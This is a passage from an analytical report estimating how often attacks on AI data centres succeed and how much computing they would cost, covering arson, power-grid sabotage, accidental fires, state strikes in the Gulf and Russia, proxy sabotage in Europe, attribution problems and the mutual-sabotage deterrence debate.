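The evidence conflicts on whether people acting alone are harder to stop. START found that 63% of plots by actual or possible "lone wolves" had some success. Strom and colleagues found that nearly 30% of plots by individuals went ahead, compared with 16% of plots by groups. But Smith and colleagues found that 49% of incidents by individuals failed, compared with 35% of those by four or more people. The most likely explanation is that ideology confounds the comparison. The environmental and far-left groups in the court records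 mostly worked in small cells and usually succeeded, while jihadists more often acted alone and more often failed.

Police priorities also explain part of the difference. Strom and colleagues note that investigators usually give small attacks on property less attention than threats to life. That may be changing for data centres, since the FBI has increased its contact with operators. There is no evidence yet on whether this contact has stopped any attacks.

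### What could change the odds at data centres

Nobody has measured how much guarding reduces successful attacks on data centres, and there are too few attacks to measure it. Both attacks since 2025 hit unfinished buildings, which is weak evidence that guarding helps. If a third of European sites were unfinished, as in the United States, and the attackers chose at random, the chance of both picking an unfinished one would be about one in nine. Guarding could explain the pattern, but so could opposition peaking before a site opens. If the building boom draws attackers towards construction sites, more attempts will probably succeed, but each will destroy less working compute.

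Britain designated its data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gives operators closer support from the government and the security agencies. There was no known attack on a British data centre in the years before the designation or since, so the British record can't show whether it works. In the United States, many data centres are already covered by the information technology sector on the Homeland Security list of critical infrastructure sectors, and in 2026 Americans were still debating whether to give AI data centres explicit status.

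The power grid gives some idea of how critical-infrastructure status might affect attacks on data centres. After the shooting at the Metcalf substation, federal regulators ordered utilities in 2014 to protect their most important substations. Reported incidents still reached a record in 2022, but this is weak evidence against the rule, since the rule covers only a small fraction of substations and most incidents are minor. A status that requires protection could have more effect than one that only brings advice. The status could also bring heavier penalties, and civil-liberties groups object that American states have used "critical infrastructure" laws to punish protesters as well as saboteurs. Long sentences also deter little if attackers expect to get away, as the people who shot at Metcalf have so far.

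Non-state groups already use armed drones in wars. The Houthis attacked Abu Dhabi with them in 2022, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, have repeatedly hit power stations with them since early 2025. Both groups have allegedly had help from foreign governments, so it is doubtful how far their record applies to groups without such help.

The record of drone attacks is much thinner in countries at peace. American agencies concluded that somebody had probably tried to disrupt a Pennsylvania substation with a drone in 2020, but the drone did no damage. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a Tennessee man who had allegedly planned to attack a Nashville substation with a drone carrying explosives. Undercover FBI employees had been in contact with him before the arrest.

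No non-state drone attack on a data centre is on record. But drones could increase the share of attempts that reach a site, because most security was designed to stop intruders on the ground. This is a reason to raise the upper end of the range for the next few years, though there is too little evidence to say by how much.

### The two shares

The share of attempts that succeed depends mainly on the mix of attackers. Suppose some attempts are sabotage of property, like the fire at Meudon, and the rest are more ambitious plots, like Pendley's.

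A success rate of 80% to 95% seems reasonable for property sabotage. The 78% from court records is probably too low because it leaves out unsolved attacks. The count of zero foiled out of more than 135 certainly overstates attackers' success, because a small arson that police prevent may never make the news. For ambitious plots, the American studies suggest a success rate of about 20%. The true rate could be as high as 40%, because many foiled plots may never have been serious and the far right has succeeded more often than jihadists.

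Of the three known attempts on data centres since 2020, Pendley's and the two in Europe, two were property sabotage. That supports a central guess of about 70% for sabotage, with a wide margin on either side.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property sabotage as a share of all attempts | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Share of sabotage that gets through | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of ambitious plots that get through | 20% | 30% | 40% |
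| **Share of all attempts that get through** | **50%** | **72%** | **90%** |

The central figure is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. The low and high columns combine assumptions that all lower or all raise the figure, so the true value is unlikely to fall outside that range unless the mix of attackers changes, as it would with a wave of accelerationist plots.

The share of these attacks that do damage is harder to estimate. Of the 23 recorded attacks on computing sites since 1969, 20 (87%) probably did damage, but harmless attacks are much less likely to be recorded. If there was one unrecorded harmless attack for every three recorded attacks, the share falls to about 65%. If there was one for every recorded attack, it falls to 43%. A range of 40% to 85%, with 65% as the central figure, covers these cases. Most of the recorded attacks also happened when computer centres had less protection than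 a modern campus, which is a reason to prefer the lower half of the range for working AI sites.

Multiplying the central figures gives 0.72 × 0.65 ≈ 0.47, so about half of all attempts would do some damage. The low and high figures give 20% and about 77%. Damage here includes a burnt digger or a broken window, and most such attacks would cause no loss of computing. A plot capable of disabling a whole campus would need more people and more preparation, which makes it more like the Baltimore plot than the Meudon fire. For attacks on that scale, the share that gets through is better estimated at 20% to 40% than at 72%.

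## How much computing an attack would cost

The computing lost in an attack depends on how many chips stop and for how long. Repair bills are a poor measure of this loss, because an arson attack can cost millions of euros without stopping any chips, and a power cut can stop every chip on a site while leaving them undamaged.

### From physical damage to lost computing

Fire or explosives can destroy chips outright, and the operator then loses their output until it has bought and installed new ones. Chips that survive still stop if the site loses power, cooling or its network connection, or if the operator shuts the building while investigators work and crews clean up smoke and water. Some of this work can move to other sites. Putting these together:

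**compute lost = (chips destroyed × time to replace them) + (surviving chips × time switched off) + work to redo − work moved to idle chips elsewhere**

Suppose a fire at a hypothetical campus of 500,000 H100-equivalents destroys a tenth of the chips, which take six months to replace, and shuts down the other 450,000 for two weeks. The campus loses 25,000 H100-equivalent-years of computing from the destroyed chips and about 17,000 from the others. The total, about 42,000, is 8% of what the campus would have produced in a year.

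The last term is easy to overestimate. If a company moves its customers from a damaged campus to chips that were training a model, the customers may notice nothing, but the training stops and the world loses just as much computing. The same is true if the company diverts new chips from another project. Only moving work to idle chips reduces the loss, and large numbers of AI chips rarely sit idle while demand exceeds supply.

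Replacing equipment may also be slow. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, describes a global shortage of critical data-centre equipment and significant delays in obtaining it.

### Training runs and public services

Training a large model links many thousands of chips in one computation, and if a few fail, all of them can stop. Developers therefore regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one after an interruption. Interruptions are routine. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and still kept the run going more than 90% of the time.

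If a developer saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop destroys half an hour of work on average. On 100,000 H100-equivalents that is about 6 H100-equivalent-years, while a week without power would lose about 1,900. The length of the outage matters far more than the lost work, unless a fire also destroys the only checkpoints. If that happened on the sixtieth day of a run on those chips, about 16,000 H100-equivalent-years of work would be lost. Keeping a copy at another site removes nearly all of that risk.

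Unlike a training run, a public service such as a chatbot has little accumulated work to lose, and its operator can spread requests over many sites because each request is independent. But the loss is immediate, because a user who needed an answer at noon may have no use for it the next day. A training run that pauses for a week finishes a week late, or less if the developer can find another site with enough linked chips. Donnellan and colleagues say that a failure at a training site could be expensive even if no customer noticed it, and that outages at the new AI sites are not yet well understood. Evidence on how long an outage from an attack might last therefore has to come from elsewhere.

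### Attacks on power supplies

Anarchists in Germany and France have repeatedly cut the electricity to factories and city districts. The most persistent group is the Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group"), a German network that, according to Lubrano, has carried out at least 13 attacks on railways, power lines and other technology infrastructure since 2011.

Its costliest attack was a fire that cut power to Tesla's car factory in Grünheide, near Berlin, in March 2024. The factory built no cars for about a week, and nearby households lost power for a shorter time. Tesla put its loss at several hundred million euros. That is plausible for lost sales, because managers said the factory was missing out on more than 1,000 cars a day. At an assumed €45,000 a car, seven days come to about €315 million. The lost profit was surely smaller, since Tesla saved on materials and could make up some of the production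 later.

On 9 September 2025 a fire at power lines in south-east Berlin blacked out the Adlershof technology park, where about 29,600 people work. Anarchists claimed the attack, but not under the Vulkangruppe's name. About 50,000 households lost power, some for more than 60 hours, according to the opening question in Laatsch (2026), *Linksterroristischer Anschlag / Treptow-Köpenick Stromausfall infolge eines Brandanschlags am 09. September 2025*, an exchange between a member of Berlin's parliament and the city government. WISTA announced in *Power supply restored at Adlershof Technology Park* (2025) that the park had power again on 11 September.

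Lubrano puts the damage at Adlershof in the tens of millions of euros, which is believable given the park's own figures. Technologiepark Adlershof's *Trotz Anschlag in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 revenues and budgets of the park's companies and institutes as just over €4.2 billion, or about €11.5 million a day. At that rate, a complete stop of two and a half days would amount to about €29 million. The total for the year still grew by about 5%.

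The Vulkangruppe claimed the next attack, a fire at power cables in south-west Berlin on 3 January 2026. It cut off about 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses, and OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, calls it the city's longest power cut since 1945. *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026), a log kept by the grid operator Stromnetz Berlin, shows that at least 21,000 households had power back before 7 January, and the rest got it back that day, about 100 hours after the fire. The operator restored supply with temporary lines and expects to finish the permanent repairs at the end of 2026, so an outage can be much shorter than the repair.

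No official total exists for the cost of the January attack. According to *Lehren aus dem Blackout in Berlin (5)* (Franco and Wapler, 2026), Berlin's government told the city's parliament that it had not counted business losses because businesses had no duty to report them. Residents had filed about 2,800 claims worth just over €1 million, mostly for hotel stays. *Linksterroristischer Anschlag auf die Berliner Stromversorgung* (Brinker, 2026), a similar parliamentary exchange, lists about €200,000 in damage to technical equipment at the Freie Universität and more than €100,000 at the research centre Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin. The full cost is probably many times higher than these partial figures.

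There is also some doubt about who was responsible. OSW reports that the authorities confirmed the claim was authentic, but Duitsland Instituut, a Dutch centre for German studies, describes a later letter in which a group calling itself the original Vulkangruppe distanced itself. The wording of the first letter had led some people to suspect Russian speakers, and a second letter denied it.

| Attack | Customers without power | Duration | Cost |
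|---|---|---|---|
| Grenoble area, 2022 | Thousands of people, hundreds of businesses | Unclear | Unknown |
| Grünheide, March 2024 | Tesla's factory and nearby households | About a week of lost production | Several hundred million euros, according to Tesla |
| Cannes area, May 2025 | About 160,000 homes | Several hours | Unknown |
| Adlershof, September 2025 | About 50,000 households and many businesses | Over 60 hours for some | Tens of millions of euros |
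| South-west Berlin, January 2026 | About 45,400 households, 2,200 businesses | Up to about 100 hours | No total |

The number of customers affected is a poor guide to an attack's cost. The Cannes attack affected more than three times as many homes as either Berlin attack, but only for hours. The Grünheide attack probably cost the most because it stopped one very expensive factory. An AI campus is also a single, very expensive site.

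Nobody has reported a data centre losing service in any of these five attacks, including the January one, although the Vulkangruppe objected to AI's use of electricity in its statement about that attack. RTÉ (2026) reports that the attack disrupted trains and internet access, and that the group said it had aimed at the fossil fuel industry and had not intended to cause power cuts. Small server rooms in the area must have gone down, but larger sites normally have their own backup power, as hospitals do. According to a reply to members of the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, all six hospitals in the affected area ran on their own generators until engineers reconnected them within 48 hours. Some companies had working generators too.

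This is moderately good evidence that a local blackout alone seldom stops a well-prepared data centre, but weak evidence about AI campuses, because none of the largest ones was in the affected areas. Few of these outages would have reached level 3, which requires more than a week. Only the Grünheide stoppage came close.

### Two accidental fires

Arsonists have not burned down a modern data centre, so accidents are the best guide to the worst cases. On 10 March 2021 a fire at the Strasbourg site of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, destroyed one of four data centres and damaged another. The destroyed building had room for about 30,000 servers. The internet research company Netcraft counted 3.6 million websites that went offline.

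OVHcloud also had to switch off the other two buildings, which did not burn, and took roughly two weeks to bring them back. Most customers with backups elsewhere were running again within weeks. Some customers lost their data permanently, including one whose backups were in the same building as the originals. In 2023 a court in Lille ordered OVHcloud to compensate that customer.

South Korea's government took longer to recover. On 26 September 2025 a battery fire at its data centre in Daejeon burned some 740 servers, according to early Korean reports, and took about 22 hours to put out. The fire destroyed 96 government systems, but 709 went offline because staff had to shut down the rest of the site. About half were working again within four weeks, and the last ones returned around the end of December. The government also permanently lost 858 terabytes of files because it had no backup.

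In Daejeon, the fire destroyed only about 14% of the systems that went offline. If the proportion were the same at an AI campus, most of the early loss would come from undamaged chips that were switched off, and the destroyed chips would account for most of the total loss only if replacing them took many months. The Daejeon and Strasbourg sites would both count as level 3. Neither fire is much evidence about level 4, since the Strasbourg fire did not destroy all the buildings even at a compact site, and an AI campus's chips are usually spread over several large buildings.

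### How often data centres fail by accident

The Energy Incident Register, a public list of fires and power failures compiled from news and other open sources, lists 93 data-centre incidents from 2010 to October 2026. Fires and overheating accounted for 52 of them, and the register classed 18 as major. It lists eight incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to mid-October. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* takes its title from these figures.

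The increase looks smaller after a correction. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026) reports that the register later grew to 174 incidents, of which only 50 date from 2024 or later, so almost all the additions were older cases that the compilers had missed. The yearly rate since 2024 was about five times the earlier average on the original figures, but is only about twice as high on the revised ones, assuming the added cases also date from 2010 or later. The number of data centres also grew, so the rate per site may hardly have changed.

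According to Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026), the number of outages is rising while the rate per data centre is falling. Half of the operators that answered Uptime's 2025 survey reported an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. Donnellan and colleagues find a gradual rise in major fires and suggest that the rapid construction of new sites may partly explain it.

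If the 20 incidents of 2025 happened among Data Center Map's 11,102 sites, the rate was 1.8 per 1,000 site-years, about twenty times the recent rate of known attacks. The true ratio is probably higher, since most small power failures never reach the news. Operators therefore already spend heavily on surviving failures, which also limits the harm a small attack can do. Sabotage differs from an accident because an attacker can choose the time and place and may try again after the repairs.

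### Many small losses and a few very large ones

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events account for a large share of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed because one billionaire in a group of a thousand people can own more than everyone else combined, whereas even the tallest person adds almost nothing to the group's combined height.

Outages seem to follow the same pattern. In Uptime's 2025 survey, 43% of operators said their latest major outage cost less than $100,000, while 20% said it cost more than $1 million. Donnellan and colleagues list ten of the worst public outages of 2025. They include a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar that cost an estimated £1.9 billion and another on the retailer Marks & Spencer that cost about £300 million. Two of the ten were fires, and none was a physical attack.

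Researchers have studied the tail of terrorism most closely through casualties. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, in a 2007 study of attacks worldwide since 1968, found that the number of people killed or injured in severe attacks roughly follows a power law. In such a distribution, the chance that an event is at least as large as x is

P(X ≥ x) = (x / m)^(−1.4),

where m is the smallest size to which the law applies. The exponent comes from their estimate of about 2.4 for the density of events, minus one. An attack ten times as large is then about 25 times as rare, because 10^1.4 ≈ 25. That is a much slower decline than for a bell curve, on which an event ten times the average would practically never happen.

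The formula also implies that the worst 10% of severe attacks cause about 52% of all casualties, and the worst 1% about 27%. Twenty damaging attacks on computing sites have been recorded since 1969. If losses at data centres followed the same formula, a sample of 20 would have an 82% chance of including none of the worst 1% of attacks.

There are good reasons not to apply the power law directly to computing. It was fitted to casualties, which people who burn property usually try to avoid. Other curves, such as the log-normal, often fit this kind of data almost as well and give extreme events a lower probability. A power law also has no upper limit, whereas an attacker can't destroy more chips than a site holds, though that number is rising quickly as companies build larger campuses. The casualty data support the weaker conclusion that an estimate of lost computing should include rare large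 losses, even though no non-state attack has yet caused one.

### One large campus out for a month

How much would the world lose if the largest AI campus went dark for a month? The calculation rests on these assumptions:

1. The campus has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate for the largest site.
2. The world has 48 million running, which assumes that the stock tripled in 2026.
3. Every chip on the campus stops for 30 days, and then all of them restart.
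4. The attack destroys no chips, and the developers have checkpoints elsewhere.
5. No work moves to idle chips at other sites.
6. The world's stock stays constant for the year used in the comparison.

The share of the world's AI compute that stops is 1.5 ÷ 48 ≈ 3.1%. The amount of computing lost is

1,500,000 × 30/365 ≈ 123,000 H100-equivalent-years,

which is 123,000 ÷ 48,000,000 ≈ 0.26% of what the world's chips could do in a year. The leading developers could lose about 6% of their capacity for the month if the campus served only them.

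The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. An average site holds about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, based on the 86 sites Epoch AI was tracking in September 2026.

| Scenario | Share of world AI compute stopped | Computing lost, H100-equivalent-years | Share of a year's world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracked site, 30 days | 0.5% | 20,000 | 0.04% |
| Largest campus, 30 days | 3.1% | 123,000 | 0.26% |
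| Largest campus, half its chips destroyed and replaced after a year | 3.1%, then 1.6% | 812,000 | 1.7% |
| Five largest campuses, 30 days | About 10% | 395,000 | 0.8% |

Destroying half the chips at a campus eliminates more than six times as much computing as a month's blackout there, and about twice as much as a month's blackout at all five of the largest campuses, although fewer chips stop. The replacement time is the least certain number in the table, and it affects the loss in that scenario more than anything else. If replacement took six months instead of a year, the loss would fall to about 436,000.

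A month-long stoppage is a pessimistic assumption if an attack only cuts the power, since the longest stoppage in the European cases lasted about a week. If the largest campus stopped for a week, the world would lose about 29,000 H100-equivalent-years of computing, or 0.06% of its yearly total. A month is more realistic after a large fire, judging by the fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon, but a fire would probably also destroy some of the chips.

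The second assumption matters too. If the world's stock only doubled in 2026, to 32 million, the largest campus would hold 4.7% of it. If the stock instead keeps tripling every year, new chips would return the world to its pre-attack capacity in about 11 days, even with the campus still offline. The world would still have 1.5 million fewer chips running than without the attack.

The company that relies on the campus would suffer far more. At the end of 2025 one leading developer had up to half of its computing capacity at a single site. If that were still true, it would lose up to half a month of its total computing in a month's outage, or about 4% of a year's. The outage could delay its next model by longer if no other site had enough linked chips to continue the training run.

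## Data centres as targets of states and their proxies

Governments have already caused outages much longer than the one-month stoppage calculated above. Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in Bahrain have kept them offline since April 2026, and Amazon does not plan to report on their future until early 2027. Governments can also act through proxies, whose attacks may look exactly like an extremist's.

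### The strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in February 2026. Within days, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). According to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters called the Emirates strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre.

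Amazon divides each cloud region into separate "availability zones" so that one accident does not stop them all. The drones seriously impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates. The third kept running, although some of its services depended on the damaged zones, according to a copy of Amazon's statement on Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*.

Amazon's Bahrain region was worse affected, and Amazon confirmed that drone activity disrupted it again later in March (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). In April a second zone failed and the whole region went offline. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported 31 disrupted services across both countries at the end of that month, and Amazon had stopped billing customers there. A week later the database company MongoDB,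 which runs its customers' databases on Amazon's machines, wrote in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that it could not move or restore anything it had in Bahrain.

Iran struck the Bahrain site again on 21 July, this time with missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports Iran's claim, which Amazon did not confirm, but satellite images showed extensive damage, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). CNN counted at least five data centres in the Gulf region that Iran or the United States had attacked by early August, including an Iranian site that American forces hit in response.

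The July strike came after two agreements that should have made an attack less likely. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* dates a ceasefire to April, and Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026) describes a memorandum of understanding between Iran and the United States in June. A forecast that assumes a ceasefire ends the risk would have missed the July attack.

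Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that in September Amazon gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. The damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones, which was more than the backup arrangements could handle. Amazon was still working on the other two zones in the Emirates. Most customers had already moved to other regions, so they recovered much sooner than the sites did.

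The Gulf outages count as level 3, and they lasted far longer than those after the accidental fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon, where most services returned within weeks. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the damage and how much from the danger of rebuilding within range of Iranian missiles. Either way, assuming a one-month outage is optimistic for a site that a state has bombed and may bomb again.

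### The effect on investment

Iran has increasingly directed its threats at AI. In March, its Revolutionary Guards published lists of regional targets that included Google, Microsoft and Oracle sites. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, extended the threat to AI facilities, and he repeated it at the end of November. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes his prediction of the "greatest economic crisis of the century" if Iran hits the data centres that American companies are building in the Gulf.

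That prediction is very hard to believe, because most of the world's large AI sites are outside the Gulf and Iran could destroy only a small share of AI compute. Share prices could fall by more than the loss justified, but a crash worse than 1929, which Rezaei also predicted, would need a much larger cause. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London quoted in Dominican Republic Post, takes the threat seriously. He says Iran can cause significant disruption, but that this is different from systematically destroying the region's digital infrastructure.

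The threats may matter more by deterring companies from building data centres. OpenAI was expected to take one gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre complex in the Emirates, which is more than the average capacity of the five largest AI sites operating today. More than a year after the announcement, it had not signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war is an obvious possible reason, but a project of that size can stall for many others. The Emirates are considering putting data centres underground.

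Insurance has also become more expensive and sometimes unavailable. A broker told CNN that some clients were reconsidering projects and some insurers were declining the risk. Gulf governments still have the money and want to build. If foreign companies stay away, future strikes will have less AI compute to hit, which would partly limit the physical risk.

### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026 drones hit three data centres in Russia's Ryazan, Kaluga and Vladimir regions. They belong to Yandex, a Russian technology company that runs a search engine, a cloud business and its own AI models. h.ua's *Атака безпілотників на дата-центр «Яндекса» у Володимирі* (2026), a digest of Ukrainian reports, dates the attacks to 8, 9 and 11 October. The drones were almost certainly Ukrainian, since Ukraine has long struck industry deep inside Russia, and Ukrainian media compared the attacks to earlier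 Russian strikes on two data centres in Kyiv.

The third attack did the most visible harm. Yandex said that it had completely shut down the Vladimir site and that nobody was hurt (Reuters, *Russia’s Yandex says data centre in Vladimir area shut down*, 2026). The outage affected more than 80 cloud services, and users had trouble with taxi and banking apps (The Moscow Times, *Дроны атаковали третий дата-центр «Яндекса» за неделю*, 2026). It also interrupted outside developers' access to Yandex's language model, and about 5,000 nearby residents lost electricity. Yandex then added drone attacks to the events for which it accepts no liability.

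The Vladimir outage belongs at level 2, or at level 3 if the shutdown lasted more than a week. The timing of the strikes matters more for a forecast than the severity of the outage, because a level 4 event would probably involve more than one site. The attacker reached three Yandex sites in four days. These sites are far smaller than the largest American campuses, but the strikes show that a state at war can attack several data centres almost at once.

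### Sabotage through proxies in Europe

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European governments have accused it of a covert campaign of arson, explosions, vandalism and cable damage elsewhere in Europe. Russia denies this.

In *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025), Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted three attacks in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Transport and government targets each accounted for about a quarter. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, also found a steep rise from 2023 to 2024, followed by a fall in early 2025. By the end of 2025, the Associated Press had counted about 145 incidents since the invasion, a much higher figure because it included cyberattacks, propaganda and spying. None of these counts covers 2026, so they don't show whether the campaign has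 since grown or faded.

Recruiters approach many of the attackers on messaging apps such as Telegram and offer them money for a single job, so these attackers are not Russian agents in the traditional sense. In March 2024 a group of young men burned a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had dealt online with people linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and in 2025 a British court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. In May 2024 a fire damaged an IKEA store in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors said that Russian military intelligence was behind it, and that the recruiters had promised two Ukrainian teenagers €10,000 and a used BMW.

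Such recruits are cheap, and a government loses little when police arrest them. They are usually unskilled, so most of their attacks resemble the property sabotage described earlier more than a military strike. One exception was a fire in May 2024 that destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre with about 1,400 shops. The Polish government blamed Russian intelligence a year later.

Data centres do not stand out among the targets in these counts, and there is no proven case of a proxy attacking one. That could change quickly because a few officials choose the targets. If they directed one job in 34 at a data centre, proxies would attack data centres in Europe roughly once a year, about as often as all non-state actors now do worldwide.

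### How investigators attribute an attack

The strongest evidence that a government was involved in an attack is a conviction based on messages and payments, as in the London case. A criminal charge is weaker. Next is a government's public accusation, which may rest on secret intelligence that outsiders can't check. The weakest is an analyst's inference from the target, for example that Russia must have ordered a warehouse fire because the warehouse was full of aid for Ukraine.

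The published counts mix these. Jones's count includes damage by ships' anchors to cables under the Baltic Sea, but some Western intelligence officials believed that several of those cases were accidents. In 2025 a Finnish court dismissed the case against the officers of one such ship for lack of jurisdiction, leaving open whether the damage was deliberate.

Motive alone does not establish who set fire to the Starlink ground station in Poland on 23 September 2026. Russia has an obvious motive, because Ukraine's army relies on Starlink and Poland has paid for many of its terminals. But Starlink belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and some anarchists have attacked Musk's businesses for their own reasons. The best-known example is the 2024 anarchist arson that stopped production at Tesla's German factory.

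The most concrete public evidence is a series of arrests far from the scene. DCD reported that Turkish police had detained 85 people over the fire by October. Burning one ground station doesn't take 85 people, so the police presumably suspect a wider network of recruiters, paymasters or sympathisers. If they are right, a lone attacker or a small local cell is less likely, but the organisers could still have worked for a government, a criminal group for hire, or a cause.

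On this evidence, the allegation is against the people arrested, and a Russian role remains a plausible suspicion. The fire should therefore stay unattributed, counted in the high estimates for both proxies and non-state actors but in neither low estimate. Messages or payments traced to an intelligence service would settle the attribution, and a trial might, but neither is likely soon, given that Poland took a year to accuse Russia over the shopping centre.

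### How misattribution distorts the rates

Some proxies pose as extremists. In late 2024 somebody disabled more than 270 parked cars in Germany and left stickers showing a Green politician. Police at first suspected climate activists. According to the magazine *Der Spiegel*, a suspect later told investigators that a Russian contact had paid for each car disabled. If that is true, the attack was falsely made to look like environmental extremism just before a national election.

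Analysts can also make the opposite error and count a domestic attack as foreign. After the anarchist attack on Berlin's power supply in January 2026, the wording of the claim of responsibility made some people suspect Russian speakers. If Russia was not involved, an analyst who accepted that suspicion would have made this error.

Suppose, for illustration, that extremists and proxies each set ten fires in a year, and that investigators mistake four of the proxies' fires for extremism and one of the extremists' fires for foreign sabotage. They would then record 13 extremist fires and seven proxy fires. The total would still be 20, but the recorded non-state rate would be 30% too high and the proxy rate 30% too low.

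Leaving out unsolved fires would lower both rates. It would probably lower the proxy rate more, because police may catch the person who lit a fire without identifying the person who paid for it.

The problem is worse for data centres because there are so few cases. The rate of 0.09 attacks per 1,000 site-years is based on two since January 2025. Extinction Rebellion's action in Amsterdam is not in doubt. The evidence that the Meudon fire was a non-state attack is largely an anarchist cell's own claim, and if the fire turned out to be paid work for a state, the non-state rate would fall by half, to about 0.05. Wrongly counting a single proxy attack as non-state would raise the rate from 0.09 to about 0.14.

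Misattribution can also make a forecast wrong even when the total number of attacks is right. A government can abruptly end or expand a campaign of paid sabotage. An analyst who mistook Russian-paid arson for an anarchist revival might expect it to continue long after a peace settlement had removed Russia's reason for paying.

### What restrains states

States can do much more damage than extremists, but they have rarely attacked data centres in peacetime, mainly because they fear retaliation. A country that destroys a rival's AI campus invites an attack on its own data centres, ports or power stations, and possibly a war. The more it has to lose, the stronger this restraint should be. China and the United States both have large AI sectors, so each is vulnerable to the other. Iran has much less AI compute than the countries it threatens, and when American forces hit one of its data centres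 the loss was probably tolerable.

Secrecy weakens the restraint, which exposure partly restores. Poland imposed mild penalties when it closed the Russian consulate in Kraków after blaming Russia for the shopping-centre fire, and the last remaining one, in Gdańsk, after an explosion on a railway line in November 2025. American officials privately gave Moscow a stronger warning after the discovery in 2024 of incendiary devices in parcels sent through the courier DHL, which they feared could bring down an aircraft. That warning might have contributed to the fall in sabotage in early 2025, but Russia was also hoping for a favourable peace deal from a new American president.

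War removes most of these restraints, because the attacker is already suffering retaliation. All the known state strikes on data centres in 2026 happened in or alongside a war. Rezaei's threat in November applied only if the United States resumed its strikes. Iran is therefore threatening the data centres to deter those strikes, which gives it a reason not to destroy them while the truce holds.

Military use of commercial data centres weakens restraint too. Iran justified its July attack by pointing out that Amazon provides cloud services to the American military, and Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the Gulf sites serve military as well as civilian purposes. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. They also own a large part of the world's AI compute,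 so by Iran's reasoning much of it would be a military target. The laws of war are stricter, requiring an attacker to show that the particular site makes an effective contribution to military action and to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state might also attack an AI campus to stop the AI itself. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

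The argument's premise is that a country with far more capable AI than anyone else could dominate its rivals, perhaps by disabling their nuclear forces. Even a country that wanted only to win the race might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore act before such a project succeeded, starting with spying, moving on to covert and then open cyberattacks, and bombing the data centres as a last resort. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The paper argues that this situation largely exists already, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on clear limits, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect one another's projects.

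Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues that outsiders could not reliably tell how close a project was to a breakthrough, so they might miss a real one or start a war over a false alarm. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that intelligence agencies have many sources inside large projects and that deterrence has never needed perfect information. Their reply is reasonable for a project that employs thousands of people, but less convincing if AI systems do more and more of the research, since progress could then be fast and involve few humans.

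In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the proposal lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence stable. Everyone could recognise a nuclear launch, but AI research advances gradually and has no comparable line. Nuclear retaliation was also certain to be devastating, whereas sabotage might only delay a project.

The figures on compute support the second of these objections. At the recent growth rate, new chips would replace the capacity of even the largest campus within two weeks. A single developer would suffer much more, but its model weights and research would survive if it kept copies elsewhere. To hold back a determined rival for long, a state would have to hit many sites repeatedly, which amounts to war. In 2025, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised the related concern that a policy of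 preventive attack could destabilise relations between the great powers.

Iran's strikes are poor evidence for or against the theory. They show that a state will attack commercial data centres in a war, but Iran wanted to harm the American economy and military, and did not claim to be stopping anyone from building a dangerous AI. Still, the motive the theory describes would grow as AI advances. If a government came to believe that a rival was months away from decisive superiority, fear of retaliation might no longer restrain it. In that case it would choose the very largest campuses, so this motive contributes far more to level 4 than to the lower levels.

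### States, proxies and non-state actors compared

The table covers attacks on computing sites, except where it mentions other targets.

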